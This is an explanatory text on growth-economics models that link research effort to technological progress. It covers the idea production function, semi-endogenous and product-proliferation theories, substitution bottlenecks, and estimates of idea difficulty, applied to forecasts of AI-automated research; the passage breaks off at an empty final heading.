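# Models linking research effort to technological progress, and the bottlenecks that change their forecasts

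## What research effort, progress and a bottleneck mean in these models

Growth economists treat technological progress as something people produce. Researchers spend time and money to find new ideas, and those ideas let everyone else produce more. A single equation links the amount of research effort to the pace of progress, and one of its terms captures whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. Economists developed the equation to explain the long-run growth of countries. Forecasters now use it to work out what would happen if AI systems did the research, including research on building better AI.

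The equation takes its present form because research effort has risen for decades without faster productivity growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured American research effort decade by decade. It divided the country's spending on research, software and similar products by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives a rough count of the researchers that the money could have hired. That count has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth was flat or falling. Many growth models had assumed that the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers. On that assumption, an economy whose productivity grew 1% a year in the 1930s would have reached 23% a year by the 2000s. These figures cover only the United States, but *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes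 the same pattern across the world's most advanced economies, where the rate of progress has been roughly constant for more than a century while the number of researchers has greatly increased.

### Ideas and the technology level

Ideas differ from most goods in that any number of people can use one at the same time. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) illustrates this by comparing computers with spreadsheet software. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but a spreadsheet program written once can serve them all. Economists call goods that can be shared in this way nonrival, and Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for work that put this property at the centre of growth theory.

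A firm can double its output by building a second identical factory and hiring a second identical workforce, using the same blueprint for both. Since doubling the machines and workers alone doubles output, doubling the ideas as well must more than double it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. Because people produce the ideas, income per person also depends on the total number of researchers.

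The models represent that stock as one number, the technology level A. It has no natural unit, so only its ratios are meaningful. If A doubles, current knowledge has become twice as productive. For AI software, A is the amount of useful work one unit of computing power yields. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computing power, A has doubled.

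Progress can mean the absolute gain in A per year, written dA/dt, or the growth rate, which is that gain divided by A. If A goes from 100 to 102 in a year, the gain is 2 points and the growth rate is 2%. If A starts at 200, the same 2-point gain is a growth rate of 1%. Much of the confusion about whether ideas are "getting harder to find" comes from mixing up these two measures.

For a whole economy, the usual stand-in for A is total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth is the output growth left over after accounting for growth in capital and labour. Suppose output grows 3% in a year, capital 3% and labour 1%, and that capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds. Capital then contributes 1% and labour 0.67%, so the remaining 1.33% is TFP growth. TFP can't be observed directly, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that the estimated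 history of A depends on how researchers treat education, the wage share and GDP itself. TFP can also rise without new ideas, for example when employers stop shutting capable people out of a profession. Jones therefore splits TFP into ideas and how well the economy allocates its resources.

### The idea production function

The equation itself, which economists call the idea production function, reads:

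dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

R is research effort, which modellers may measure as the number of researchers, spending adjusted for wages and prices, or a mix of labour and computing power. The constant δ only sets the units.

The duplication parameter λ is the percentage gain in the pace of progress from 1% more effort at the same moment. If λ is 1, a field that goes from 100 researchers to 200 progresses twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it progresses only 1.41 times as fast (2^0.5), because some newcomers repeat what others are doing or wait for results they need. The equation allows a λ above 1, which would mean researchers make one another more productive.

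Idea difficulty, β, governs how fast the growth rate falls as technology advances while effort stays the same. Take a field with a technology level of 100 that grows 4% a year, and look at it again when the level has reached 200 with no change in the number of researchers:

| β | Growth rate at level 200 | Absolute gain per year (4 points at level 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 5.7 points |
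| 1 | 2% | 4 points |
| 2 | 1% | 2 points |

A constant number of researchers sustains a constant growth rate only in the top row. For any β above 0, steady growth needs ever more research effort, which economists call semi-endogenous growth. When β exceeds 1, as in the bottom row, past discoveries reduce even the absolute gain, an effect called fishing-out.

The third parameter, the returns to research (r), is the ratio λ/β. It is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. On a balanced growth path, where everything grows at a constant rate, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Technology therefore grows r times as fast as effort. If r is 0.5, effort that grows 4% a year supports technology growth of 2% a year.

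### The same equation in other notations

Many papers write φ for 1−β, so that the equation ends in A^φ. A φ of 0 is the same as a β of 1, and a φ below 1 is the same as a β above 0. A negative φ means fishing-out. The sign of φ shows whether past discoveries help or hinder progress in absolute terms, and the sign of β shows whether they help or hinder its growth rate.

The letter r can stand for the returns to research, λ/β, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for 1 + λ − β. With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, the returns to research are 2, while Ord's r is 1.5. Both measures equal 1 when λ equals β, and they always agree on whether a field is above or below 1. Their values otherwise differ, unless β is 1, in which case both equal λ. Research effort also has several symbols, including E in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter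 and colleagues, 2026) and S in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

| Work | Effort | Idea difficulty | Returns to research, λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | R | β, or φ = 1−β | no single letter |
| Erdil and colleagues | I | β | r |
| Chan and colleagues | E | β | r |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | S | β | no single letter |
| Ord | L | β | no single letter; r means 1+λ−β |
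| Cunningham and colleagues | L or R | 1 minus the elasticity of dA/dt to A | "return to R&D" |

An elasticity, the term used in the last row, is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay constant. Both λ and 1−β are elasticities.

### Three shapes of growth

The quickest way to tell the possible paths apart is to look at how long each doubling of A takes. In these three series the first doubling always takes two years:

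| Shape | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | A is 16 times its start after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 2 years | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 years |
| Exponential | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 years |
| Hyperbolic | 2 years | 1 | ½ | ¼ | 3¾ years |

The equation produces the slowing series when β is 1 and effort is constant. Technology gains the same amount every year, so each gain is a smaller fraction of the total. The exponential series corresponds to a β of 0. In the hyperbolic series, the doubling times are 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never add up to more than 4, so the equation implies infinitely many doublings before the end of year four. If β is positive, constant effort can't produce this series. Effort would have to grow with A, as it might if AI did the research.

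Using a hyperbolic model doesn't require believing that technology will actually become infinite. Ord compares hyperbolic growth with exponential population growth, which describes the early years well but fails as food or space runs out. A hyperbola may likewise fit a long stretch of progress before some limit takes over. Not every path that grows faster than an exponential is a hyperbola. If dA/dt equals A times the logarithm of A, the growth rate keeps rising, but A stays finite at every date.

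Authors also define "explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time. They call the milder case, where AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour, "self-sustaining acceleration". Chan and colleagues use "explosion" to mean a dramatic speed-up that squeezes years of advances into months or less, which can happen without capabilities reaching infinity in finite time.

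### Substitution and bottlenecks

So far R has been a single quantity, but research uses several inputs, such as people, AI systems and computing power for experiments. Forecasts depend heavily on how well one input can substitute for another.

A bakery shows the principle. It needs bakers and ovens. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one replaces the other: when ovens become 1% cheaper relative to bakers' wages, a bakery that minimises its costs raises its number of ovens per baker by σ per cent. The standard formula for output Y from ovens K and bakers L, with equal weights, is

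Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Suppose one baker and one oven make one batch of bread, and the owner then adds ovens without hiring anyone:

| Ovens | 1 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1 batch | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| σ = 1 | 1 batch | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| σ = 2 | 1 batch | 4.33 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

With σ at 0.5, the first nine extra ovens add 82% to output and the next ninety add 9%. The lone baker can never make more than two batches, however many ovens there are. With σ at 2, ovens can replace much of the baker's work, and output keeps rising. The middle row is the borderline case, which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Output has no ceiling there, but each tenfold increase in ovens only about triples it.

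An input is a bottleneck when the other inputs are poor substitutes for it (σ below 1) and it grows more slowly than they do. The bakery also needs flour, but flour is not a bottleneck if its supply keeps up with demand. When both conditions hold, Trammell and Korinek note, the growth rate of output eventually falls to that of the slowest-growing input. If the number of ovens grows 50% a year and the number of bakers grows 1%, bread output eventually grows 1% a year.

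Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same idea to tasks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and call them weak links. When σ is below 1, total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if the output of every other task is infinite. Jones (2026) gives a research example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where computers invert matrices almost instantly but people still choose which matrix to invert.

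The ceiling on output depends on the exact value of σ. In the bakery formula, a σ of 0.2 caps output at 1.2 times its starting level, and a σ of 0.8 caps it at 16 times. Saying that there is a bottleneck is therefore of little use without an estimate of σ, since a sixteenfold rise may be enough for a forecast to come true. Growth can also accelerate for a while and then stall as the scarce input begins to limit output.

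Some papers report ρ instead of the elasticity of substitution σ, where σ = 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and economists call the inputs gross complements. If ρ is 0, σ equals 1. If ρ is between 0 and 1, σ is above 1 and the inputs are gross substitutes. If ρ is exactly 1, they are perfect substitutes. The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek uses ε for the elasticity of substitution, while σ in Jones's 2021 article measures how strongly ideas raise output.

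### The order of work

Building a forecast takes seven steps, and each uses the results of the earlier ones. A reader can check someone else's forecast by following the steps in the same order and asking at each one whether the numbers come from data or assumptions.

1. **Equation.** Decide what A stands for and whether growth at constant effort can last or must slow.
2. **Measurement.** Find a series for effort and a series for technology that belong together. A count that leaves out contributors whose numbers grew at a different pace will distort everything downstream.
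3. **Returns.** Estimate λ and β from those series, or at least their ratio r, and keep the range of uncertainty along with the central figure.
4. **Feedback.** Specify how much a better technology adds to research effort. For AI, this means how much research a more efficient or more capable system can do.
5. **Bottlenecks.** List the inputs that AI does not multiply, such as human judgement, computing power, data and waiting time, and give each one a growth rate and a σ.
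6. **Projection.** Run the equations forward from a stated starting date and carry the ranges through to the result.
7. **Check.** Compare the first stretch of the projected path with what laboratories actually record, and go back to whichever step produced the mismatch.

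## Choosing the equation that links effort to progress

The equations differ mainly in what happens to growth when research effort stays constant. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, growth continues at the same rate forever. In semi-endogenous models, it gradually declines. In a later family of models, it continues as long as the effort behind each product stays constant. All of these models can fit steady past growth, but they give very different forecasts for a world that suddenly has many more researchers.

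### Romer's equation and the missing acceleration

Romer's model sets β at 0 and λ at 1, which reduces the idea production function to

growth rate of A = δR

In Romer's model, if 1,000 researchers produce 2% growth this year, the same 1,000 will produce 2% every year, and 2,000 would produce 4%. Romer held the population constant, so growth was constant too. A government could raise growth permanently by paying more people to do research.

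Jones (1995) compared Romer's equation with data from the United States, Japan, Germany and France. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan's rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. The equation implies that American productivity growth should have risen about fivefold. Instead, productivity growth had no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

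Countries borrow one another's ideas, so a single country may be the wrong unit for this test. But researcher numbers rose strongly in all four countries, and Jones points out that pooling them would leave the mismatch in place. Some other influence might have cancelled out the extra researchers, but only by strengthening exponentially for decades at just the right pace.

Romer's equation also needs β to be exactly 0. Even a β of −0.1 would let a constant number of researchers produce hyperbolic growth.

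### Deriving the semi-endogenous growth rate

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept the idea that people produce growth through research, but changed Romer's model to fit the data. In his version, the growth rate of A is δ R^λ A^(−β), with β above 0.

Call this growth rate g, and let research effort grow at a rate n. Effort that grows n% a year pushes g up by λn% a year. Technology that grows g% a year pulls g down by βg% a year. Putting the two together gives the percentage rate at which g itself changes:

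rate of change of g = λn − βg

The growth rate is steady when the two terms cancel, so the balanced rate is

g = λn/β

Growth slows when g is above this value, because the downward pull is stronger, and speeds up when g is below it. As long as effort keeps growing at n, g therefore approaches this value wherever it starts.

Bloom and colleagues obtained a β of 3.1 for the American economy from its research effort and productivity growth. With that β and a λ of 1, technology grows 4/3.1, or about 1.3%, a year if research effort grows 4% a year. At that pace, technology doubles in 54 years, while research effort rises 8.6-fold.

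A β of 3.1 is a case of fishing-out. Each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can achieve by a factor of 8.6 (2^3.1), and their absolute gain per year by a factor of 4.3 (2^2.1).

Whether a field counts as a case of fishing-out depends on the units of A. Suppose one analyst measures a technology by A and another by its square. The second measure grows twice as fast in percentage terms, and its β is half as large. A β of 1.6 becomes 0.8, so the field no longer counts as a case of fishing-out, although nothing about the research has changed. The choice of units affects the size of β but not its sign, so an estimate of β is only usable with the measure of A that produced it.

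The balanced rate depends on λ, β and the growth of effort, but not on the level of effort, so a permanent research subsidy has no effect on the long-run growth rate. Many economists disliked this result. Since the share of people who do research can't exceed 100%, effort measured in people can't outgrow the population forever. Better training doesn't remove this limit. Jones gives the example of a society where everyone studies for 20 years, which makes its researchers more productive than unschooled ones, but only by a constant factor.

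### When effort stops growing, or jumps

If the number of researchers levels off, n is 0 and only the downward pull remains. The growth rate then follows

g = g₀/(1 + β g₀ t)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start and t is the number of years since. In the example β times g₀ is 4% a year, so growth halves after 25 years. It takes another 50 years to halve again.

| Years after effort stops growing | Growth rate | Technology (start = 1) | Technology if effort had kept growing 4% a year |
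|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.65% | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 0.43% | 1.43 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 0.26% | 1.68 | 3.63 |

Technology still has no ceiling in this case, but Jones shows that it approaches a finite level when the number of researchers falls at a constant rate. With effort falling 1% a year in the example, that level is 1.68 times the starting one. Romer's equation also has a ceiling with the same decline, at 3.6 times the starting level.

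A one-off doubling of effort raises growth only temporarily. Suppose the number of researchers doubles overnight and then goes back to growing 4% a year. Technology growth jumps from 1.3% to 2.6%, but the faster progress makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so growth falls halfway back to 1.3% in about ten years. In the long run, technology grows at the old rate but is 25% more advanced than it would have been without the doubling (2^(1/3.1) = 1.25).

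Solving the equation for the level of technology explains both results:

A = (A₀^β + βK)^(1/β)

K is the sum, over every year since the start, of that year's research effort raised to the power λ and multiplied by δ. If λ is 1, 1,000 researchers working for ten years produce the same progress as 10,000 working for one year, but if λ is below 1, the 10,000 produce less.

These adjustments can take a long time. Jones calculates that growth takes 14 years to fall halfway from 2% to a long-run rate of 1% if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2. A low β is therefore hard to tell apart from Romer's β of 0 in an economy that grows slowly.

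At constant effort, the pace of the slowdown depends on β multiplied by the growth rate, so a fast-growing technology can slow quickly even if its β is small. Jones puts β for computer chips at about 0.2, only a fifteenth of the economy's, but the number of transistors on a chip grew 35% a year. The product is 7% a year, compared with 4% for the whole economy in the example. With constant effort, growth in chip density would have halved in about 14 years, compared with 25 for the economy.

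### Where β comes from

The equation describes research in aggregate, and several models try to derive it from what researchers do. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 search model, which Jones counts among the classic semi-endogenous models, researchers draw new techniques at random, and a draw counts as progress only if it beats the best technique so far. Improvements therefore become rarer as draws accumulate.

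How quickly better techniques become rarer depends on how common extremely good techniques are. Suppose the chance that a randomly drawn technique exceeds some quality x is x^(−α). Doubling the quality of the best technique then requires 2^α times as many draws in total, which matches the idea production function with λ equal to 1 and β equal to α. A β of 3.1 means that techniques at least twice as good as a given one are 8.6 times as rare. If the distribution has thinner tails, as the distribution of human height does, no constant β fits. Each doubling then requires a larger multiple of draws than the last, and even exponential growth in research yields slower than exponential growth in technology.

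Martin Weitzman's 1998 model starts from the observation that new ideas combine old ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) retells its example of Thomas Edison, who came up with an electric lighting network by combining the light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, 100 can form 4,950 and 1,000 can form 499,500. On this account the supply of possible ideas never runs short, and progress is limited by the work of finding the good ones. According to *The Network Structure of Economic Output* (2011), Weitzman used the model to explain why growth doesn't accelerate, treating it as an information problem. If each researcher can test a fixed number of pairs a year and a fixed share of them succeed, the stock of ideas grows by the same number every year. That corresponds to a β of 1 when A is a count of ideas.

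A later model by Charles Jones combines search with recombination. With N ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are 2^N possible recipes, or about a thousand for 10 ingredients and a million for 20. If recipe quality has a thin-tailed (exponential) distribution, the best of 2^N recipes is roughly proportional to N, because the number of recipes grows fast enough to offset the rarity of very good ones. Technology then grows at the same rate as the number of ingredients. β depends on how hard new ingredients are to find, and is 1 if each takes the same amount of work. These results assume that someone can evaluate every recipe.

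These models can't provide a value of β for a forecast because nobody has observed the distribution of undiscovered ideas. They are more useful for judging whether a past value will hold. An AI system that tests candidates faster increases research effort without changing β, but one that changes which ideas researchers look for could also change λ or β.

Bazzichi and colleagues model a change of this kind. Firms choose between combining closely related ideas, which usually works but gains little, and combining distant ones, which is riskier but gains more. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors, so each successful firm has less time to profit before a rival displaces it. Under some conditions, firms at first become more ambitious as AI takes over more research tasks, then return to small improvements. They cite a study of the natural sciences by Hao and colleagues,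 in which scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. More papers on a narrower range of topics would suggest more duplication, and so a lower λ.

### How much past growth came from one-time changes

If the balanced rate depends only on growing effort, how fast would the United States have grown without its many temporary boosts? One was education. Fewer than a quarter of American adults had finished high school in 1940, and more than 80% had by 1993, according to Jones (2002). Another was the share of American workers doing R&D, which tripled between 1950 and 1993. Neither trend can continue indefinitely.

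The 2021 article by Jones divides the roughly 2% annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s as follows:

| Source | Percentage points a year | Can it last? |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | No, years in school level off |
| More people in work | 0.2 | No, the share can't pass 100% |
| Better allocation of workers and capital | 0.3 | No, it stops when nothing is misallocated |
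| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | No, the share can't pass 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Yes, while the population grows |

More than 80% of the growth came from sources that must eventually run out. If nothing replaced them, long-run growth would be 0.3% a year.

Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the research figure is its least certain part. Jones assumes that each 1% of extra research effort eventually raises technology by a third of a per cent, close to the 0.32% implied by a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1, and then takes the growth of the research share to be whatever remains unexplained. Jones also suspects that official figures undercount research, for example by leaving out most of the work of starting a new firm.

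The slowdown could also be far off. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as researchers, so their share could rise for a long time. Jones calculates that tripling the number of researchers would eventually raise income per person by 44%. But growth in American research employment has already slowed, from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% a year between 2003 and 2018. In a semi-endogenous model, a permanent slowdown of that size in research effort would eventually lower growth by the same proportion, a little over a third.

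### Spreading research over more products

The main rival to this view keeps Romer's β of 0 and explains the missing acceleration differently. A larger economy has more researchers, but it also has more products for them to work on. Alwyn Young proposed this in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, arguing that extra research effort may go into a greater variety of solutions to similar problems. In Young's example, more types of contraceptives help users without speeding up the improvement of any one type. Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others built further models on this idea. Economists call them product-proliferation, Schumpeterian or second-generation endogenous growth models.

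Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, put the competing theories into a single equation. In the notation used here, with Q for the number of products, it reads:

growth rate of A = δ (R/Q)^λ A^(−β)

| Model | β | Number of products (Q) | Steady growth requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer | 0 | constant | constant effort |
| Semi-endogenous | above 0 | constant | growing effort |
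| Product proliferation | 0 | proportional to population | constant effort per product |

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, with 10 researchers on each, and each product improves 2% a year. If the population doubles and there are now 2,000 researchers and 200 products, each product still has 10 researchers and still improves 2% a year. Consumers also gain from the wider choice, so a growing population adds to measured growth, but that contribution is steady too.

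The number of products grows with the population because a larger market has room for more small monopolies. Inventors need profits to cover development costs, and a new product gives them such a monopoly, while improving an existing product may earn an outsider little.

Growth in these models can therefore continue without a growing population. Policy can also raise growth permanently, for example through a subsidy that increases the number of researchers per product from 10 to 12. But besides a β of exactly 0, these models need the number of products to grow at exactly the same rate as the number of researchers. If products multiplied a little more slowly, effort per product would keep rising and growth would accelerate, while growth would slow if they multiplied a little faster.

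### What the statistical tests found

Ha and Howitt tested the two theories on American data from the second half of the twentieth century. Semi-endogenous theory links the growth of technology to the growth of research effort. The growth rate of the number of researchers in five leading economies, including the United States, fell by more than two-thirds over the period, yet American productivity growth had no overall trend, dipping until about 1975 and then recovering. Product-proliferation theory links the growth of technology to the share of resources that goes into research, and American R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000.

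They then ran a more formal test, based on cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each drifts without returning to a fixed level but some combination of them does return. Given steady productivity growth, semi-endogenous theory implies that research effort and technology should be cointegrated, and Ha and Howitt found no sign of this with any of three measures of effort. Product-proliferation theory implies that effort per product should return to a fixed level, and all seven of their measures of effort per product passed that test. They also report that semi-endogenous theory did worse at forecasting productivity, because it kept predicting a slowdown that hadn't happened by 2000.

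Other studies support the same conclusion. Ha and Howitt cite Laincz and Peretto's finding that R&D staff per business establishment, a stand-in for effort per product, did not increase between 1964 and 2001. Ji and Seater (2019) count several papers by Jakob Madsen, one written with James Ang, as further strong support.

The evidence is weaker than this list suggests. Five of Ha and Howitt's seven measures of effort per product had a statistically significant upward trend, which counts against a theory in which they should be flat. One of them, the number of researchers in the five countries per American worker, rose each year by about 2% of its average. R&D spending would also have trended upward if Ha and Howitt had left out military and space research. They had no researcher counts outside the United States for the years before 1965, so they used estimates.

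Ha and Howitt also acknowledge that failing to find cointegration doesn't prove its absence, and that 50 years may be too short if adjustment is slow. But slow adjustment offers only limited support for semi-endogenous growth. With a β near 3, growth should move halfway to its new rate within a few decades at most, so a slowdown in effort that began in the 1950s should have visibly slowed growth by 2000. The semi-endogenous case gets more help from the slower American productivity growth since about 2003, which Jones notes, because the test data end just before then.

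The theory of Young, Peretto and Howitt has a different problem. It requires β to be 0 within each product line, but Bloom and colleagues found that progress on individual products, from computer chips to soybeans, also took more and more research.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) reconcile this finding with continued growth in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*. In their model, ideas get harder to find within a product until its maker runs out of improvements. New firms then introduce new products with plenty of room for improvement. For example, film cameras developed from simple boxes into sophisticated reflex models and then had little left to gain, but digital cameras had sensors and image processing that could be improved. When the researchers calibrate the model to American data, ending population growth of 1% a year lowers long-run growth in income per person only from 2% to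 1.78%. In a semi-endogenous model with no other source of growing effort, income growth would eventually fall to zero.

That result requires new products to start at a quality proportional to the average of existing products, so that they start out better as existing products improve. Aghion and colleagues say that if new products started at a fixed quality, quality growth would stall and the model would become semi-endogenous. The dispute over β therefore shifts from how existing products improve to how new ones are invented. They also say the dispute has lasted 30 years because, when adjustment is slow, it is very hard to tell a change in the long-run growth rate from a change in the level.

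### What happens if the product range shrinks

In product proliferation models, spreading research over more products slows growth, so concentrating it on fewer should speed growth up. Supporters of these models apparently overlooked this. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell (2025) found that almost all the published models imply infinite output in an arbitrarily short time if the range of products shrinks fast enough.

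In the example with 1,000 researchers, 100 products and a λ of 1, cutting the range to 10 products puts 100 researchers on each and raises growth from 2% to 20%. Consumers lose variety only once. Even if that loss halved the value of everything they consume, the extra 18 points of growth would make up for it in about four years. Cutting the range to a single product would raise growth to 200%. The models allow this because they assume that a large enough quantity of old products can substitute for missing new ones.

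Taken literally, the argument assumes that the product range can shrink smoothly towards zero and that researchers can switch fields at once. Trammell grants that neither assumption is realistic. But even with some friction, the models imply that a government, or perhaps a single large company, could at any time have become enormously rich by making fewer kinds of product, and none has done so. A later working paper, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), estimates that under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the variety of goods available in early modern times would be worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in the level of consumption.

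Young's original model is the one exception that Trammell found. In it, adding researchers to the same product achieves almost nothing, because returns diminish so severely that progress rises roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of their number. Aghion and colleagues avoid the problem similarly, by capping how fast any product can improve. The 2026 working paper calls severely diminishing returns empirically questionable. It also argues that assuming them almost rules out any effect of extra researchers from the start, which leaves little for product proliferation to explain.

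The finding is a strong reason not to use a standard product-proliferation model for forecasts in which research effort per product changes a great deal. It is weaker evidence against the general idea that some research goes into increasing product variety. Trammell's best guess is that most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher happened because ideas got harder to find.

### What each equation predicts from automated research

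Suppose AI raised research effort tenfold overnight, starting from growth of 1.3% a year, and effort afterwards returned to its earlier growth rate. With a λ of 1, the equations give:

| Equation | Growth just afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Romer | 13% | stays at 13% or more |
| Semi-endogenous, β = 3.1 | 13% | returns to 1.3%, with technology 2.1 times as high as otherwise |
| Product proliferation, ten times as many products | 1.3%, plus a one-time gain from variety | 1.3% |
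| Product proliferation, same products | 13% | stays at 13% |

In the semi-endogenous case, half of the extra growth disappears within two and a half years. In the last row, severely diminishing returns of the kind Young assumed would remove most of the gain.

A single jump leaves out the feedback that arises when better technology adds to research effort. Trammell notes that with this feedback, semi-endogenous models can produce hyperbolic growth even if AI automates only part of production and research.

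Product-proliferation models widen the range of possible outcomes in both directions. If returns diminish severely, there may be a maximum rate at which a product can be improved, however many automated researchers work on it. Robots could still build more robots, with each generation doing so more efficiently. Trammell concludes that the growth rate would then rise without limit, but at most exponentially, so output would never become infinite at a finite date. If returns don't diminish severely, fast growth has always been possible for anyone who could concentrate research on fewer products. Automated researchers could then achieve it just by coordinating better than people do, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell finds this much less plausible.

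### When each equation holds

For a forecast about one technology, such as AI software, the semi-endogenous equation is the safest starting point because it includes Romer's equation as the case where β is 0. Forecasters can then estimate β from the data. Setting β to 0 in advance is reasonable only over periods in which β times the growth rate is too small to matter.

| Equation | Holds when | Signs that it is the wrong choice |
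|---|---|---|
| Romer (β = 0) | the same effort keeps producing the same percentage gains | effort has multiplied while growth has stayed flat |
| Semi-endogenous (β above 0) | steady percentage gains take ever more effort | effort has stopped growing for longer than the model's halving time, and growth hasn't slowed |
| Product proliferation | new researchers mostly go to new products, and each product improves steadily with constant effort | effort per product has risen without faster improvement, or the model implies huge gains from making fewer products |

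Most of these errors show up when the chosen equation is applied to the actual history of research effort and its predictions are compared with past progress. Romer's equation fails this test for the American economy, where its prediction is off by a factor of five.

It won't catch every error, because research can become less productive for reasons unrelated to the level of technology. Trammell mentions two other explanations from economists and commentators, growing red tape and the diversion of effort into capturing existing wealth. If rules and paperwork have slowed researchers down, the fitted β will include the delay as if ideas had become harder to find. The equation would match the past equally well but wrongly predict that research stays just as hard after the rules change.

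## Measuring research effort and what it yields

Applying the semi-endogenous equation to data requires one series for research effort and one for technology. Bloom and colleagues' procedure for doing this works for a single product as well as for a whole economy. Most objections to their results concern choices the procedure leaves open, such as which unit to measure progress in or whose research to count.

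### From a research budget to a value of β

The procedure has three steps:

1. Divide each year's research spending by that year's wage for skilled workers. A budget of $10 million pays for 200 researchers at $50,000 each, and $40 million pays for 400 at $100,000. Spending has quadrupled, but effort has only doubled.
2. Choose a series for technology and calculate its growth rate.
3. Divide the growth rate by effort. The result is research productivity.

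If λ is 1, research productivity equals δA^(−β) in the idea production function. It therefore falls by about β% for every 1% that technology advances, which gives

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the best-known application. Bloom and colleagues treat it as steady growth of 35% a year. They measured effort by adding up the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, including firms that no longer exist, and dividing the total by the wages of male graduates. Effort in 2014 was 18 times its 1971 level. Since chip density grew no faster, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2.

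The result depends on which research counts as chip research:

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 |
| Broad definition, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 |
| Intel only, narrow definition | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 |

All four values of β assume a λ of 1. When growth is steady, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.5, the baseline β would be 0.1, but the returns to research, r, would still be about 5.

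### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise in very different fields. The ranges in the table run between results from a broad and a narrow count of research. For crops, the broad count includes research on crop protection, such as pesticides, and the narrow one covers only seeds. For diseases, spending figures don't exist, so the broad count is all medical publications on the disease and the narrow one is only those on clinical trials.

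| Field | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | 12- to 52-fold fall |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | 6- to 19-fold fall |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | 4- to 12-fold fall |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 1.7- to 11-fold | between a 1.7-fold rise and a 4-fold fall |
| Cancer, all types | 3.5- to 14-fold | 1.2- to 5-fold fall |
| Heart disease | 5- to 24-fold | 5- to 25-fold fall |
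| 149 listed firms, sales over four decades | 14-fold | 40-fold fall |
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold fall |

Wherever growth slowed, as it did for corn and for the economy, research productivity fell by more than research effort rose. Cotton is the only case in which research productivity rises under one definition of research and falls under another. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards, so a single β fits it badly. Research productivity also fell in Census data on American manufacturers, which help check whether listed firms are unusual. It fell by 7.8% a year when Bloom and colleagues measured effort by deflating research budgets, and by 6% a year when they counted scientists directly.

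Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the whole economy (6.8% a year against 5.1%), yet chips have a much lower β (0.2 against 3.1) because each year of chip research produced so much more progress. Doubling cumulative research input yields about five doublings of chip density but only a third of a doubling of TFP. Bloom and colleagues use this to explain why companies kept investing heavily in chip research even as its productivity fell sharply.

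### Growth rates or absolute gains

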